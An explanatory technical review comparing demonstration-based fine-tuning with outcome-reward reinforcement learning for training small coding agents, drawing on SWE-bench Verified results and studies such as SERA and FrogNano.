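# Process demonstrations and outcome rewards in training weaker language models to code

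## Training on a process and training on an outcome

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Developers first train such a model on a large amount of text and code, then train it further for particular kinds of work, such as repairing software. In that task, the model receives a bug report and a project's source code, and has to change the code to fix the bug. The strongest systems now almost always succeed on standard tests. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, measured a top score of 99.4% on 642 such tasks. Many smaller, cheaper models do far worse, so anyone who wants to run a model privately or at low cost has reason to train one of them further.

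A developer can train a weaker model to code by showing it the steps of the work, usually as a stronger model carried them out. Or the developer can supply only the result, either as a finished fix to copy or as a pass/fail verdict on the model's own attempts. Researchers disagree about which of these a weaker model needs, and some would rather grade each step of the model's own attempts.

### One bug as three kinds of training data

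Django, a Python framework for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. It checked each name against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and certain symbols from start to end, but in Python `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text. The fix changes two lines of one file, replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces both the bug report and the patch, which lists the lines to delete and add.

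The simplest training example pairs a bug report with the patch that fixes it. This outcome pair contains the right answer but doesn't show how to reach it, including which file to open, how to confirm the bug, and how to check that the fix broke nothing else.

Developers record the process by having a capable model do the job. A language model only produces text, so it works inside a scaffold, a program that gives it tools such as a file viewer and a command line, runs the commands it writes and returns their output. A strong model might search Django's code for `UsernameValidator`, read the file `validators.py`, run a three-line script to confirm that the validator accepts a name ending in a line break, edit the two patterns, run the script again, run the project's tests and submit. The full record of reasoning, commands and outputs is a trajectory. It serves as a process demonstration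 when a developer trains another model (the student) to reproduce what the strong model (the teacher) did. *R2E-Gym* (2025) collected 3,321 successful trajectories from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet across 2,048 tasks. *SWE-smith* (2025) also kept only trajectories in which the teacher resolved the task, a filter known as rejection sampling.

A developer can also train the model without showing it a solution. The model gets the report, a working copy of Django and a scaffold, and makes its own attempt. A grader applies the resulting patch, runs tests the model never saw, and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they do not. Outcome RL is reinforcement learning that uses only this number as the reward. A passing attempt gets a 1 whether the model went straight to the right file or ran forty commands before finding it.

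*Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field's training data along the same lines, into static pairs, executable environments and trajectories. Anyone can pull outcome pairs from a project's public history. Rewards require a working installation of the project for every task, with tests that run. Demonstrations require a teacher, and *SERA* (Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of one SWE-smith trajectory at about $0.52.

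### Copying: a loss over tokens

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) treats the outcome pair and the demonstration with one formula. Call the bug report x and the text to copy y, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Write π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) for the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, when it has the report and all the earlier correct tokens in front of it. The loss is

L = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

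and training adjusts the model's parameters to make L smaller. A token to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, while a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. The push is therefore strongest where the model would have written something else. What it learns to match, as Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) note in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, is the exact wording of the example.

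In the Django outcome pair, y is a patch of a few short lines, while in the demonstration it is a whole trajectory. Shen and colleagues observe that trajectories often need 32,000 tokens of context or more. The student doesn't need to predict what a tool will print, so *R2E-Gym* trained on the teacher's thoughts and actions. With either kind of data, even a student that would never have found the fix in a thousand tries can learn from the loss, because someone else wrote the correct text.

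### Rewarding: the group-relative advantage

In reinforcement learning the model writes the text itself, and the trainer needs a way to turn a bare 1 or 0 into an adjustment. The widely used recipe is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematics rather than code. The model attempts the same task G times, and the attempts earn rewards r₁, r₂ and so on. Attempt i then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

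Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training weights every token in an attempt by the attempt's advantage. Tokens become more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model tries the Django bug eight times and passes twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward and the mean are 0, so every numerator is 0. If all eight succeed, every reward and the mean are 1, so the numerators are again 0. The denominator is also 0 in both cases, so software usually adds a tiny constant to it to make the advantage 0. When every advantage is 0, the reward doesn't change any of the model's parameters.

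Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove something more exact. Let k of the G attempts pass. The mean is then k/G, and the standard deviation is σ = √(k(G − k)) / G. Write s₊ for the average change in the parameters that would make the passing attempts more likely, and s₋ for the same average over the failing ones. The k passing attempts each have advantage (1 − k/G)/σ and the G − k failing attempts each have −(k/G)/σ. Summing over the group and dividing by G gives an update of

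g = [k(G − k) / (G²σ)] × (s₊ − s₋) = σ × (s₊ − s₋)

since k(G − k)/G² is just σ². The spread of the rewards is thus also the multiplier on the update. In a group of eight it is 0 when nothing passes, 0.33 with one pass, 0.43 with two, and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at an even split.

The proof leaves out GRPO's cap on the size of each update and its penalty that keeps the model close to a reference copy of itself. The penalty still contributes to the gradient when the advantages are zero, as the formula in *DeepSeekMath* shows, but it carries no information about the bug. *DAPO* (2025) discards all-pass and all-fail groups and keeps sampling until each batch contains only mixed ones. This prevents groups with zero advantages from diluting the batch, but the model still learns nothing from a task it always fails. How often a weak model produces a mixed group depends on its success rate.

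### Two distinctions that often blur

Training methods differ in what the signal attaches to and in who produced the attempt, two matters that discussions of "process" and "outcome" training tend to mix up. The signal can attach to the finished result or to the steps. The attempt can come from another author, whom the model imitates, or from the model itself, in which case the trainer reinforces or discourages it. Either can change without the other, which makes four combinations.

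| | Signal on the result | Signal on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (someone else's attempt) | SFT on outcome pairs: copy the Django patch | SFT on trajectories: copy the search, the script, the edit and the test run |
| Reinforcement (the model's own attempt) | Outcome RL: 1 if the hidden tests pass, 0 if not | Step rewards: a score for each search, edit or test run |

SFT on trajectories and outcome RL are diagonally opposite in this table, so comparing them changes both variables at once. If SFT does better, the reason may be the detail of the steps or simply having a teacher who could do the task. Only a comparison within a row or column can separate these two explanations.

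*DeepSeekMath* adapts the same arithmetic to step rewards. A learned judge scores every step, the trainer normalises the scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. The model can then still learn from eight failed attempts if their steps earned different scores.

Some methods combine features of both kinds of training. Deng and colleagues give the student the opening part of a teacher's solution and let it write its own reasoning and next action. They reward the action for its similarity to the teacher's, measured as twice the length of the matching text divided by the combined length of the two actions. This is reinforcement learning because the student produces the step, but all the information in the reward comes from a demonstration. Rejection sampling instead uses outcomes to select demonstrations. The SWE-smith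 team kept trajectories based on their final result, and the student then copied every step of them. If the student's own trajectories go through the same filter, the method becomes a crude form of outcome RL. In *DeepSeekMath*'s scheme, a correct attempt then has weight 1 and an incorrect one weight 0, so training ignores the failures instead of penalizing them.

### Weak at what?

A weak model is one that rarely or never completes the task at hand. It is usually small, but size is a poor guide. Deng and colleagues call a problem hard if, among k answers sampled from the model being trained, the share of correct ones is at or below a small threshold. By that definition, whether a problem is hard or a model is weak depends on both the model and the problem.

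A model's score can differ greatly between writing code directly and working through a scaffold. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scored 52.92 when it wrote code directly and 0.0 when it had to use a scaffold called SWE-agent with a limit of ten steps. SWE-agent-LM-7B, a model fine-tuned for that scaffold, scored 24.51 with it and 5.85 without it. The step limit accounts for part of the low scaffold scores, since the 32-billion-parameter version of the fine-tuned model rose from 39.62 to 63.51 when it had 75 steps. Still, a model that solves about half the problems when coding directly and none in the scaffold is a reasonable candidate for outcome RL only on direct coding.

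### How SWE-bench Verified scores a fix

Much of the evidence on training coding agents rests on a single test, SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 tasks is built from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects and the change that resolved it. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two sets of tests used for scoring. FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed; for the Django bug, such a test would check that a name ending in a line break is rejected. PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the fix, and catch patches that break something else. The model sees neither set, and its patch resolves a task only if both sets pass. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved. The 500 tasks were chosen after 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three developers reviewing each task. Based on their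 reviews, 68.3% of the tasks were excluded as vague, unfairly tested or otherwise flawed.

The benchmark still had flaws. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably, and found serious defects in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. It also found that leading models had memorised some of the answers. For example, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the report and the patch for the Django username bug when given only the task's identifier. OpenAI has stopped publishing scores on the benchmark. Patches that pass the tests may also not be good enough to merge. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The share they would have accepted was about 24 percentage points below the test-based score, even after adjusting for how often they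 rejected human work. These flaws matter less in a study that scores the same model before and after training, because most of them affect both scores.

### Why scores from different sources do not line up

Comparing scores from different papers is riskier, mainly because a score depends on both the model and the scaffold. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 resolved between 2.7% and 28.3% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset, depending on the scaffold. On Verified, the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% with the bare mini-SWE-agent scaffold and 63.2% with a fuller set of tools. The research group Epoch AI found differences of up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and its *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that the effects are largest for weaker models. Newer results fit this pattern. Dan and colleagues ran three open models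 under three scaffolds each, and scores varied by 0.9 and 1.7 points for the two stronger models and by 7.5 for the weakest, although scores above 95% leave little room for variation.

A student trained on demonstrations also learns the habits of the scaffold in which the teacher worked. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) report that a fine-tuned 30-billion-parameter model scored 49.7% under OpenHands, the scaffold of its training data, and 20.4% under mini-SWE-agent. The base model, before fine-tuning, scored 25.2% and 14.0%. They attribute the wider gap to fine-tuning, which is right if the gap is measured in percentage points. But the base model also lost almost half its score, so mini-SWE-agent's bare scaffold must explain some of the fine-tuned model's drop.

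Scores also depend on when a model was tested and with what settings. The SWE-bench team cautions on its leaderboard page that results from versions 1 and 2 of its standard scaffold are not necessarily comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which covers 484 of the 500 tasks, records an upgrade in February 2026 that raised scores significantly with no change to the models. Context length matters too. Shen and colleagues report that their model scored 49.5% with 32,000 tokens of context and 54.2% with 64,000. Such a difference in settings can account for a five-point lead over a rival paper, so the most trustworthy results compare two ways of training the same base model under one scaffold, with the same limits.

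## The case for demonstrating the process first

Researchers who favour demonstrations think that a weak model fails at software repair mainly because it lacks a working procedure. It may be good at Python and still edit a file before checking that the bug is there, or submit a patch without running anything. It may also write commands in a form that the scaffold doesn't accept, and Shen and colleagues point out that such a model cannot work as a coding agent, whatever else it can do. A demonstration shows the model how to locate a bug, test a patch and format its commands. On this view, a weak model should learn from demonstrations first, and outcome rewards can be introduced once it sometimes succeeds.

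The argument rests partly on how much the model can learn from each example. Shen and colleagues sampled 100 trajectories from the SWE-smith dataset and scaled them to 32,000 tokens of context. On average, each contained about 35 calls to the teacher and 7,700 tokens written by the teacher. SFT uses all of those tokens, whereas outcome RL gets a single number from an attempt of the same length. The token count exaggerates the difference, since many of the 7,700 are easy to guess (the second half of a file name, for instance), but the student can still learn from the rest where it would have gone wrong.

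Supervised training is also simpler to run. In RL, the student works on live copies of software projects throughout training, which requires sandboxes and a system to coordinate them with the training computers. The outcome can depend on small settings and even on the random seed. SFT needs only a fixed file of trajectories. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-SWE*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 8,209 trajectories in 12 hours on eight GPUs. It reached 38.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and scores were still rising with the amount of data. They left RL for later because of the engineering involved. The 12 hours don't include generating the trajectories with proprietary models or filtering them with tests. DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese developers, have also relied on distillation for their smaller models, though Sordoni (2026), in *FrogNano*, trained a 4-billion-parameter coding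 agent with RL alone.

### From patches to procedures

In 2023 the SWE-bench team released SWE-Llama, a version of Meta's Code Llama that they had trained on outcome pairs to write a patch directly from a bug report and a set of retrieved files. Zeng and colleagues list a score of 1.2% on SWE-bench Verified for the 13-billion-parameter version.

In *Lingma SWE-GPT*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2024) at Alibaba observed that public records of software changes contain short descriptions and final patches but omit the reasoning that led the developer to the fault. They thought such data was part of the problem, so they collected about 90,000 past changes from 4,000 projects and had language models reconstruct the missing reasoning.

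The reconstruction has three stages. The model first reads the directory tree, picks out files that look relevant, views their outlines and writes a plan. It then searches for the bug with commands such as `search_func('resize')`, summing up after each result and deciding whether to look further. Finally, it writes a patch, and tries again if the patch has a syntax error or does not apply.

Ma and colleagues filtered the trajectories without running tests, by comparing each one with the developer's own patch for the same change. They kept a whole trajectory if it changed roughly the same places as the developer had and its patch read similarly. If the places matched but the patch did not, they kept the search and cut the patch-writing steps, which saved the useful part of a failed attempt. The student trained on GPT-4o's data for only the first 10 of 90 training rounds. After that it generated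 the data itself, so most of the rounds were rejection sampling on its own attempts.

The 7-billion-parameter SWE-GPT resolved 18.2% of SWE-bench Verified, about fifteen times SWE-Llama's rate with roughly half the parameters. The comparison overstates the benefit of process training, because SWE-GPT also started from a newer and stronger base model, Qwen2.5-Coder. It could also search the project, while SWE-Llama received only the files a retrieval program selected.

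The same experiment includes a fairer baseline, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which Ma and colleagues ran through their three-stage scaffold without the extra training. It scored 5.8%. So the newer model and scaffold account for roughly 4.6 of the 17 points between SWE-Llama and SWE-GPT, and training accounts for the other 12.4. The untrained score may even be inflated, since the group adjusted the prompts by hand to help models that struggled with the required format. A 72-billion-parameter model gained only 4.8 points from the same kind of training, from 25.4% to 30.2%, which fits the idea that demonstrations help most when the model doesn't already know the procedure.

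It is still unclear how much of the 12.4 points comes from the process in the data. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the patches from the same 90,000 changes, without the searching, might also have beaten 5.8%.

### SERA: two attempts and no tests

Later projects such as SWE-smith used tests to check their demonstrations, so every codebase needed a working installation and a good test suite. In January 2026, Shen and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reported that they could do without them. They had started with three researchers and 32 GPUs, and had removed parts of existing pipelines to find out which mattered. They called the resulting models SERA, for Soft-verified Efficient Repository Agents.

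The method makes a strong model, the teacher, do the same job twice. A program picks a function at random from one of 121 Python codebases and tells the teacher that there is a bug related to it, of a type drawn from a list of 51, although nobody has planted one. The teacher looks around the codebase and changes something it can improve, often by reorganising code or editing documentation. If it decides afterwards that its change did not fit the instruction, which happens about 2% of the time, the program discards the attempt and tries another prompt.

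The teacher then rereads its work and writes a pull request, the note a programmer uses to propose a change to a project. Next it returns to the original code and tries to make the same change using only that note. This second attempt resembles a real repair task because the teacher has to produce a patch from a description.

To check the second attempt, the program compares the two patches line by line. If P₁ is the set of changes in the first patch and P₂ the set in the second, the score is the share of the first patch that the second one reproduces:

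r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| / |P₁|

If the first patch has ten changed lines and the second contains seven of them, r is 0.7. Shen and colleagues call a trajectory hard-verified when r is 1 and soft-verified when r is between 0 and 1. An r of 1 means only that the teacher's second patch contains every changed line of its first. The first patch may still be wrong, and extra lines in the second do not lower r.

Overlap with a correct patch is nonetheless a sensible measure. Across 1,036 evaluation runs on SWE-bench Verified, the team found that runs whose patches overlapped more with the developers' patches also resolved more tasks. This correlation holds for whole runs, so a particular patch with high overlap may still fail.

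The main student was Qwen 3-32B, an open model that scored 24.4% before the extra training. The teacher was GLM-4.5-Air, and each score below is the average of three runs with the same amount of data. The costs cover generating the trajectories and training on them.

| Trajectories | Cost | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | $75 | 33.5% |
| 750 | $140 | 36.4% |
| 1,500 | $280 | 38.9% |
| 3,000 | $560 | 39.7% |
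| 4,200 | $784 | 41.8% |
| 7,400 | $1,382 | 44.0% |
| 16,000 | $2,987 | 46.6% |

The first 400 trajectories added 9 points, and the next 15,600 added 13. One would expect a quick early gain if the student was picking up a way of working that it could already carry out once shown. The best SERA model learned from about 25,000 trajectories generated by a stronger teacher, GLM-4.6, and reached the 49.5% mentioned earlier.

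Two groups had trained the same base model with RL. Shen and colleagues list SkyRL-Agent at 39.4% and DeepSWE at 42.2%, both with the same 32,000 tokens of context. SERA led SkyRL by 10 points with this base model and by 22 points with a smaller one, Qwen 3-8B, where SERA reached 31.7% and SkyRL 9.4%. Advocates of demonstrations predict this larger advantage for weaker students. However, the projects used different training tasks and possibly different scaffolds, and the table gives no run-to-run variation for the RL scores.

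Others have since achieved higher scores with the same general approach. Qwen 3-32B reached 59.4% after fine-tuning on Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview*, a collection of 258,000 trajectories with test results attached. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, 2026) reports 64% for another agent, nearly three times its base model's score.

### Whether the demonstration has to succeed

Shen and colleagues argue that a trajectory is valuable mainly for the skills it shows, such as interpreting an instruction, navigating a codebase and turning an intention into an edit. A teacher can do all of that well and still produce a faulty patch. If they are right, discarding unsuccessful demonstrations wastes useful training data.

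They tested this by training students on second attempts with different minimum values of r, from 0 (no filter) to 1 (complete agreement), using up to 7,400 trajectories. They also trained students on first attempts, which have no earlier patch to match. At each amount of data the students scored about the same, and the results for the different thresholds were within 2.9 points of one another. They concluded that verification gave no significant benefit.

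The statistics are less clear than that summary. The test for a difference between thresholds gave p = 0.066, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and with four thresholds and three runs each it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Any missed effect may not favour verification, because the team judged the unfiltered second attempts to be as good as the filtered ones or better. The experiment therefore suggests that filtering adds little, but it did not test how a student would do on bad patches alone, because a threshold of 0 admits every attempt, including those that matched perfectly.

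No arm of the experiment used tests, so the case for dispensing with them depends on comparisons with other datasets. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher and 4,776 trajectories for each method, Qwen 3-32B scored 30.0% after training on SERA's data and 25.3% after training on SWE-smith's test-checked data. With Claude 4 Sonnet as the teacher and 64,000 tokens of context, SERA's data gave 48.5%, while part of BugPilot, another test-checked dataset, gave 49.9% with slightly more trajectories. SERA's trajectories in these comparisons were all hard-verified, so the results are better evidence about replacing tests with line overlap than about having no check at all. SWE-smith's data also gave a much higher score, 32.6%, on an older base model, Qwen 2.5-32B, so some of SERA's lead may come from a better match with the newer Qwen.

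At least for this student, demonstrations needed to include the teacher's reasoning. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues deleted the reasoning from 4,200 trajectories, leaving only the teacher's commands and edits. The student trained on these scored 23.0%, compared with 41.0% when the reasoning was included and 24.4% for the base model, so the commands and edits alone produced no measurable improvement. The team ran the version without reasoning only once, but the 18-point gap is far larger than the one or two points by which their runs usually varied.

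The team suspects that early gains come from learning basic skills and that, once a student model has these, it may need correct code to improve further. They could not test this at the scale available to them. Their results are consistent with a training sequence in which demonstrations of mixed quality come first and tests become important later.

### How much cheaper than reinforcement learning?

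SERA's best-known claim is that it costs 26 times less than RL. The RL side of that comparison is SkyRL-Agent, which took 4,601 hours of GPU time. At $2 an hour, that comes to $9,202 for a score of 39.4%. To find out what the same score would cost with demonstrations, Shen and colleagues fitted a curve to the results in the table above:

y = c − a · x⁻ᵇ

Here y is the score, x is the cost, c is the score that the curve approaches as spending grows, and a and b determine how it approaches c. The curve reaches 39.4% at $352, and $9,202 is about 26 times that amount.

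The $352 figure is an estimate interpolated between two measured averages, 38.9% for $280 and 39.7% for $560. The cheapest set of runs that averaged above SkyRL-Agent's 39.4% cost $560, which is 16 times cheaper than SkyRL-Agent. The exact multiple means little, because the two measured averages differ by less than repeated runs of the same recipe do. For $784, the student averaged 41.8%, clearly above SkyRL-Agent and still almost 12 times cheaper, so a saving of roughly tenfold or more is well supported.

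The team's second comparison is with DeepSWE, which used 9,180 GPU-hours, or $18,360. They put the cost of matching it at 960 GPU-hours, or $1,920, so DeepSWE cost 9.6 times as much. SERA's $2,000 budget also comes from this figure. It covers 40 days on a single GPU, enough to outperform earlier systems whose data, method and code were all open. The team budgets $9,000 to match Devstral-Small-2, a strong open model of similar size.

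Some of the other figures rely on extrapolating the curve beyond the measured range. The claim that SERA is 57 times cheaper than SWE-smith uses a cost of $60, but the smallest run cost $75. The estimated $19,000 cost of matching GLM-4.5-Air is more than six times that of the largest run. The curve levels off at about 70%, which is hard to believe for students of a teacher that scores 50.5%. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast is uncertain.

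All these ratios also leave out the cost of creating the teacher. GLM-4.5-Air is an open model, so a developer can download it and pay only to run it, but its makers had already paid to give it the skills that the student copies. SkyRL-Agent had no teacher, so its cost covers the whole improvement over the base model. Leaving out the teacher's training is reasonable for someone training a small model with a good teacher available, but the ratios don't show that demonstrations are a cheaper way to produce the skill in the first place.

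### The teacher's limits

The method's dependence on a teacher is also its main limit. Shen and colleagues accept that the teacher's ability largely bounds the student's. With little data, students of GLM-4.5-Air and of the stronger GLM-4.6 did about equally well. With more data, the students of the weaker teacher levelled off. The best of them scored 46.6%, close to GLM-4.5-Air's own 50.5%, while the best student of GLM-4.6 scored 49.5% and still had room to improve towards its teacher's 60.8%.

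A student can sometimes score slightly higher than its teacher in a narrow area. Shen and colleagues trained separate students on 8,000 trajectories each from Django, Sympy and Sphinx, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, at a cost of about $1,300 per project. The student scored 52.2% on Django tasks to the teacher's 51.2%, and 51.1% on Sympy tasks to the teacher's 48.9%, though both leads are small enough to be due to chance. On Sphinx the student trailed, 37.1% to 43.5%. Shen and colleagues explain the two leads by saying that the student learned the project during training, whereas the teacher has to read it anew each time. With 64,000 tokens of context, the teacher led on all three projects, although the students had never trained with that much context.

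The student's dependence on its teacher's scaffold also showed in everyday use. When the team programmed with SERA in a different scaffold, Claude Code, the model tried to finish by calling a `submit` tool that Claude Code did not have.

These limits may not matter much for a weak model, because its teacher is much stronger. They matter a great deal for the strongest models, which have no better model to copy, and Shen and colleagues expect that RL may be the only way to improve them. For a model that mostly fails, they expect RL to bring little or no improvement. They therefore argue for starting weak models on demonstrations, but don't say when a developer should switch to RL.

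### Starting from nothing

SERA's students had already learned to program from ordinary text and code when their training began. Some researchers now introduce trajectories earlier. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) uses agent trajectories for mid-training, a phase between general pre-training and fine-tuning.

Chai (2026), in *SWE-PreTrain*, published on 6 December 2026, skipped general pre-training. Each model starts with random weights and trains only on 1,756,559 recorded agent sessions, so it has to learn everything about English, Python and bug reports from them. The sessions are mostly coding work, with some general tool use, and come from 21 sources and five coding scaffolds, including OpenHands, SWE-agent and Claude Code. Each model makes one pass through the sessions, about 63 billion tokens in total, in sequences of 32,768 tokens.

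The smallest model has 22.8 million parameters, not counting those that store its vocabulary, and is less than a thousandth the size of SERA's main student. It solved 3 of 91 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A model with 905 million parameters, trained in the same way, solved 34. Chai also trained models of matching sizes with a standard design. The smaller one solved none and the larger one solved 25. Each model had one try per task, so the difference between 3 and 0 could easily be luck, but larger models did better with both designs.

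One of the three tasks the small model solved was a bug in xarray, a Python library for scientific data. Merging two datasets could return the first dataset's own attributes instead of a copy, so editing the merged dataset's attributes also changed the original. The model inspected the project's recent history, printed a section of `merge.py`, and finished the repair within 25 tool calls. The bug report had already suggested returning a copy, so the model mostly had to supply the procedure for making the change.

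The 91 tasks are easier than the full set of 484 that the study could grade offline, because Chai chose tasks that at least three other small models had solved in earlier tests. The larger model solved 34 tasks, which is 37% of the subset and 7% of the full set. Its score on the full set lies between those figures unless it does as well on the harder tasks. The smallest model's 3 solved tasks are 0.6% of the full set. None of these percentages is comparable with SERA's 49.5%. Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the successes, since the training data contain none of the benchmark's bug reports or the code changes that fixed the bugs, and 453 of the 484 tasks have no overlap with patches in the data.

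This case is about as favourable to demonstrations as any could be. Outcome RL could hardly have started from a model with random weights, which writes random tokens and would almost never produce a valid command, let alone a fix. After learning to copy agent sessions, the same model made a few real repairs. But these sessions are full of source code and documentation printed by the tools, so models could learn both programming and procedure from them. To separate the two, someone would have to train a model of the same size on the code and patches from these sessions, without the steps in between.

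Chai describes the models as having no teacher, which is true in the sense that no other model guided their training. But someone or something else must have produced the sessions, because a model with 22.8 million random weights could not have run the searches, written the edits and reacted to the test results. Strong models wrote comparable public collections. GLM-4.5-Air and GLM-4.6 wrote the 200,000 trajectories that Shen and colleagues released, and Claude models wrote those of SWE-smith. A model trained on such sessions is imitating more capable authors, even if no single teacher wrote all of them.

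## The case for rewarding outcomes alone

Researchers who prefer outcome rewards object that a model that imitates its teacher's trajectories well ends up about as capable as the teacher, and that it copies the teacher's bad habits as well as the good ones. They would rather reward the model for passing tests, without prescribing how. Training may then produce a procedure that works well for that model, possibly one that no teacher would have demonstrated.

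The argument that the teacher's ability limits the student's follows from the SFT loss. Averaged over many trajectories, the loss is lowest when the student gives every token the same probability as the teacher, and that student would solve as many tasks as its teacher. Rejection sampling raises this limit. If a teacher solves a task in three attempts out of ten and the developer keeps only those three, a student that copied them perfectly would solve the task every time. But if the teacher never solves a task, the student has no successful attempts to copy. SERA's students came close to their teachers' overall scores without passing them, which is consistent with this argument.

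The argument about bad habits is less clear-cut. A successful trajectory may include a pointless search, and SFT makes that search more likely. Outcome RL also reinforces every token of a passing attempt, including any pointless search. But it compares many attempts at the same task, so a habit that often leads to failure will appear more in failed attempts and become less likely.

The position goes back to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek announced in January 2025. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO directly to a pre-trained model, without SFT, using mathematics, coding and logic questions with checkable answers. They rewarded the correct answer and the required format, but not the reasoning. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It also began writing much longer answers, checking its work and trying alternatives,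 although nobody had trained it on examples of this. In the revised version of their paper, the team argues that copying human solutions limits a model's performance, and that those solutions often leave out the reflection and checking it needs. R1-Zero is weak evidence about small coding agents, though, because its base model had 671 billion parameters and the team did little RL on software engineering, where evaluations took too long.

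Later work in mathematics tested much smaller models. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RL improved base models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters more than distillation did.

### FrogNano: tasks made to measure

The most detailed test of this position in software repair is FrogNano, a coding agent with 4 billion parameters that Sordoni and colleagues at Microsoft Research Montréal presented in September 2026. They trained it from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, using only RL on about 1,500 synthetic tasks, with no trajectories to copy.

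Outcome RL needs tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails. Developers usually find such tasks by running the model on a large pool of real bugs and discarding most of them. The FrogNano team instead built TaskPilot, which writes new tasks and adjusts their difficulty.

TaskPilot gives a language model a snapshot of a real software project. The language model writes a task description, a reference patch and a set of hidden tests. As in SWE-bench Verified, the patch must fix the failing tests without breaking the project's existing ones. The current version of FrogNano then makes N attempts at the task without seeing the patch or the hidden tests. If Rⱼ is 1 when attempt j passes and 0 when it fails, the estimated success rate is

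p̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ Rⱼ

In the first four iterations of training, TaskPilot aimed for a p̂ of 0.5, where the multiplier on GRPO's update is largest. When a task missed the target, TaskPilot could either discard it or revise it and have the model try again, several times if necessary.

The team illustrates this with a task from OptBinning, a Python library for sorting data into bins. The task is to find the narrowest interval that contains a given share of the data. TaskPilot produced three descriptions of the task and kept the code, the reference patch and the tests the same.

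The first description, at 1,883 characters, required the narrowest interval without specifying whether boundary points count as inside it or how to measure its width. The model never passed with this description. A 2,398-character version added that boundary points count and that the width is the upper end minus the lower end, and the model passed half the time. The shortest version, at 403 characters, named the faulty class, `RangeDetector`, and gave a call that crashes, the error message and the correct behaviour. The model passed every time with this version.

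Difficulty here depended on how precisely the description stated the requirements and how much it revealed about the bug's location, and had little to do with length. The first version may also have been unfair rather than hard, if the hidden tests depended on details it left out. A p̂ of 0 can mean that the model lacks a skill or that nobody could have known what the tests would check. Calibration usefully removes both kinds of task, but p̂ is still a poor measure of how much skill a task requires.

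### Five iterations of reinforcement learning

Each iteration begins with about 300 new tasks, calibrated to the latest version of the model. For each update, the model makes eight attempts at each of 32 tasks. After 200 updates, TaskPilot writes new tasks and the next iteration begins. The five iterations add up to 1,000 updates and 256,000 attempts, or about 170 attempts per task, so the model gets a lot of practice from a small number of tasks. Training ran on one machine with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, two for updating the model and six for generating attempts.

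The algorithm, DPPO, calculates advantages as GRPO does, but it limits updates by ignoring any token whose probability has already moved by more than 0.2 in the direction of the update. As in *DAPO*, training discards groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, but calibration leaves few of these.

The reward is slightly richer than a bare 1 or 0. A failed attempt always gets 0, while a correct attempt that runs into a limit on time or length gets 0.5. From the third iteration, the team also penalized long solutions. If the model writes n tokens and the free allowance is n₀, a successful attempt with n above n₀ earns

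R = 1 − α ln(n/n₀)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This is still outcome RL, because no step gets its own score.

FrogNano scored 61.5% on SWE-bench Verified. The team reported scores of 37.2% and 39.4% for the untrained model in two different comparisons, so training added 22 to 24 points. When the team re-evaluated every version under the same settings, it also recorded how the model worked.

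| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Steps per attempt | Tokens written per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.4% | 37.8 | 11,000 |
| Iteration 1 | 48.2% | 20.1 | 12,000 |
| Iteration 2 | 53.4% | 30.2 | 16,300 |
| Iteration 3 | 58.3% | 33.7 | 13,200 |
| Iteration 4 | 58.6% | 43.4 | 14,700 |
| Iteration 5 | 61.6% | 62.9 | 19,300 |

The first 300 tasks brought about 40% of the improvement and nearly halved the number of steps. The later gains came with longer attempts.

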